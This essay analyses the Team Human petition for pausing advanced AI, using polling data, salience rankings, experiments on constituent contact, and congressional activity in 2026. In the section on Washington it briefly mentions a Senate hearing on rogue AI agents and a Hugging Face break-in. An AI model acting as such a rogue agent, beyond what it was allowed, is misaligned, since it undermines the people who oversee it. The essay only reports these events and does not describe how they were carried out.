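Team Human tells visitors that voters are ahead of their politicians, citing 68% support for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The figure comes from a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Sanders and Casar had just announced. Common Dreams reported that 25% were opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

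Team Human describes the result accurately, but the question combined a temporary pause, lasting until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, with a permanent ban. Voters who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. Both policies would be American laws, while the petition asks for international agreements, which may be less popular. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, voters wanted regulation but split 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries.

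Other pollsters had already asked the public about a pause or a ban. The table's last row shows the Data for Progress result from September 2026. The other results are from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, which covers summer 2025; Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from that autumn; and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, from June 2026.

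| When | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe | Just under two-thirds for |
| June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
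| June 2026 | The same ban, or required safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| September 2026 | A pause until a regulator sets rules, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

The two results from June come from the same 1,007 likely voters, and the wording of the ban did not change. Support for it rose from 21% to 63% when the alternative was no rules at all. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures to make AI safe and reject both a ban and an absence of rules. The institute favours such measures itself, but that does not easily explain so large a difference. Many people who tell a pollster that they support a pause probably mean that they want something done about AI. A senator who offered mandatory testing instead might satisfy most of them, though not the petition's organisers.

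Support for a pause was also about as high in the summer of 2025 as in September 2026. Differences in the questions and samples could hide a change of a few points, but a year of alarming news does not seem to have persuaded many more people to support one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* similarly reports that Americans' broad views of AI were stable between early 2026 and the summer, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points to 61%. In February and March, 65% of all adults and a majority of Republicans (53%) had told the center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

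This leaves creators little room to add supporters. If a campaign moved every voter by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the shift that months of viewing produced in 2024, support for a pause would rise from 68% to between 71% and 72%. If only a third of voters saw the campaign, support would rise by about one point, which politicians would be unlikely to notice.

### Twenty-second out of 39

A politician might notice if people who already agree began to care about the issue. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take. Democratic pollster David Shor ranks issues by their importance to voters, and in September 2026 AI came 22nd out of 39, about level with crime, according to figures that thezvi reproduced.

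Imagine a district with 100 voters, of whom 68 favour a pause, 25 oppose it and seven have no opinion. If only one supporter would switch their vote over AI, but two opponents would because they work for a company that builds data centres, a member of Congress who backs the pause has a net loss of one vote. The other 67 supporters make no difference, since they will vote on prices, health care or immigration. If ten supporters cared enough to switch, the same member would have a net gain of eight votes. A poll on the pause would give the same result in both cases, because nobody would have changed their mind about AI.

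Salience was rising quickly when Shor published his ranking. In the week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Shor found that it had grown "as much in the last week as the previous year combined". He also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk from China. Thezvi, who shares these worries, still considered salience low and doubted that opinion had changed as much as the charts suggested.

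The experiment on creators found no effect on salience, while a single resignation apparently had a large one. The comparison is slightly unfair to creators, because those in the experiment covered several issues during a presidential election. More than 60 channels with the same message might do better. But a campaign can't easily copy the advantage of a news story, which people hear from many sources within a few days, including some that nobody paid or organised, and then discuss with one another.

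Data centres offer another way to make AI matter to voters. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about them. After Coxon's warning, he called for a pause on both data centres and AI models. His voters may have cared mainly about data centres, but they still helped a candidate who wants to pause AI models get closer to Congress. Team Human's mixture of complaints could encourage this kind of alliance.

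### Three emails in New Hampshire

Suppose some viewers do care enough to contact a legislator. Two randomised experiments suggest that this can work, at least in American state legislatures.

In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan studied a campaign in which supporters of a bill emailed a random selection of legislators. Those who received the emails were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who didn't. Each had received about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum. The review plausibly attributes the large effect to the small number of people each legislator there represents, about 3,000.

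The other experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that legislators in the groups assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in a control group. Targets of 33 and 65 calls worked no better than a target of 22. Neither the legislator's party nor the closeness of their last race made a detectable difference to the effect.

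If the number of calls doesn't matter much beyond the first few, a campaign should spread its supporters over as many districts as possible. A petition that collects 5,000 names in Los Angeles and none in Nebraska would waste most of them. But the experiment was too small to settle this, and neither bill was much like one to slow down AI. Hardly anyone outside the campaign was talking about bullying policy, so a few calls may have been all that a legislator heard about it. Bergan expects weaker effects on issues that are prominent and divisive. That is a problem for Team Human, because as AI becomes more prominent, politicians will have more reason to act but each message will stand out less.

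### What a congressional office does with a petition

A member of Congress hears from far more people. *Writing Your Representatives* gives a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and a guess of about 3,000 now. In the most optimistic case worked out earlier, Team Human gets 300,000 American signatures, or about 690 per district, which is less than a quarter of a week's messages if that guess is right. Relative to population, this is close to the New Hampshire campaign's three emails for 3,000 people, which would be about 760 in a House district. But those emails arrived before a vote on a particular bill, and Team Human's signatures do not refer to a bill.

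Signatures are also the weakest kind of message. When the Congressional Management Foundation asked senior congressional staff in 2011 what influences an undecided member, they ranked constituent visits first, then individually written messages, then lobbyists, with form messages below all three. Most still said form messages had "some influence". Staff have an obvious reason to flatter constituents, so their claim that an ordinary letter outweighs a lobbyist deserves some doubt. Their low ranking of form messages is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter constituents. Signing a petition that somebody else delivers takes even less effort than sending a form message.

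Someone who spends an evening writing to a politician about AI presumably cares about the issue and may remember it at the next election. Legislators could therefore treat a large pile of mail as a sign that their constituents cared. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) examines what happens when organisations can generate messages very cheaply. The amount of mail is a much worse guide to how much constituents care if an organisation can produce it with a web form. AI makes it less reliable still, since anyone can now ask a chatbot for a thousand letters that all sound personal.

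The review also estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. It starts with effects smaller than those in the two experiments, works out how often such a shift would have reversed a past vote, and scales the result up by population. It then doubles the number for Congress, which gets more attention. The median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. A campaign that sent 19,000 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote in Congress.

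The 195,000 messages that ControlAI counts went to politicians in two countries, mostly when there was no bill to vote on. Even if all of them had gone to Congress about the same bill, on these figures they would have had about a 10% chance of changing one vote. The estimate assumes that people write their own messages, so 300,000 signatures should have a much smaller chance than the 16% it gives for 300,000 messages. I don't put much weight on these numbers, which rest on two experiments with one bill each, but they make it hard to believe that a petition alone could pass a law. A small chance of changing an important law may still be worth the cost of a website.

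Team Human could give legislators polls of their districts, which would be more useful than signatures. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals, then sent randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in Washington Monthly. A politician who receives 690 signatures learns that 690 people care, but would need a district poll to learn what the other 759,000 think. National support for a pause is 68%, so the campaign has good reason to deliver both.

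Professional persuasion has a mixed record too. In four experiments in two state legislatures, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*) found that lobbyists had no effect on legislators' positions. But the lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, and people in the trade think influence comes from long acquaintance. These results are a reason for caution about ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians. Nearly half of those it met signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed if they had only received a letter.

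Kalla and Broockman found in an experiment that congressional offices were more willing to meet with people they knew to be donors, even ordinary donors who weren't famous. The philanthropists at CAIS's retreat could get access this way more easily than a 15-year-old who watches Preston.

### Washington in the autumn

Legislators responded to AI risk in 2026, but mostly before Team Human existed. According to thezvi, Casar came to fear extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He and Sanders announced their bill at the start of September, before Coxon resigned. One legislator reading that book may have done more for a ban on superintelligence than thousands of signatures could.

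After the resignation, lawmakers began to seek out people they had been avoiding. Soares told Intelligencer that he used to struggle for their attention. When he went to Washington after the resignation to meet one representative, at least six members dropped in, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. One person who watched the whole hearing reported that the senators already knew the details of the Hugging Face break-in and that all of them wanted tougher liability for developers and new laws. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. This is weak evidence about the other 90 or so senators, because the viewer was plainly delighted and hearings attract the most interested senators.

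The midterm elections on 3 November may matter more for AI law than any of these efforts. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But it notes that candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress would naturally take up these concerns first, and it could pass laws on all three without slowing frontier AI.

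Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few races beyond some local ones and ballot measures. Candidates' positions on AI still mattered, because campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. A treaty is harder still, because the president has to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate has to approve it. Trump has already rejected a slowdown, so the international part of Team Human's demand may have to wait for another president.

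### Who gets the credit?

Team Human began less than four weeks after Coxon's resignation, days after the White House Accord and a month before a national election, so any rise in concern since then may have other causes. According to Shor's figures, salience had already jumped before the first creator published a video. Without Team Human, it might have kept rising as the news spread or fallen as people forgot about it, and nobody can work out what Team Human added without knowing which would have happened.

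Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not solve the problem, because people who finish a video about AI and then sign were probably more worried to begin with. A survey of signers would find them very concerned even if the video had no effect.

An experiment could separate the appeal's effect from that of other news. Researchers would recruit people who already follow one of the creators but have not seen the appeal. They would pay half of them, chosen at random, to watch it, and the other half to watch a video of the same length by the same creator on another subject. Both groups would be exposed to the same news, such as a resignation or an accord, so any difference between them would come from the appeal. The researchers should ask participants whether they support a slowdown and how they rank AI among other issues, and give each a personal link to the petition to record who signs.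 They should question everyone again after three months, since the differences in policy views in the 2024 experiment had disappeared by January.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,568 people per group. If a quarter drop out, as in the 2024 experiment, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,200 in all. One video may well have only half that effect, which would require four times as many people. This is expensive for a nonprofit, though probably cheaper than a large campaign that doesn't work.

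The experiment would miss effects that spread beyond the viewers, such as press coverage or arguments at school. To include these, researchers could randomly assign a publication week to each creator who has not yet published an appeal, then survey the followers of early and late channels. They would have to pair channels of similar size so that one huge channel did not decide the result.

If CAIS has not yet delivered the signatures, it could use them to test whether signatures change what House members do. It could choose half of the 435 members at random, give them their constituents' signatures first, and deliver the rest two months later. In between, it would record which members backed a bill, asked for a briefing or spoke about AI. If about a fifth of members would have done one of these things anyway, the test could reliably detect an increase of 11 or 12 percentage points, the increase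 that telephone calls produced in Michigan. The effect in Congress is probably smaller, and a test of this size could easily miss it.
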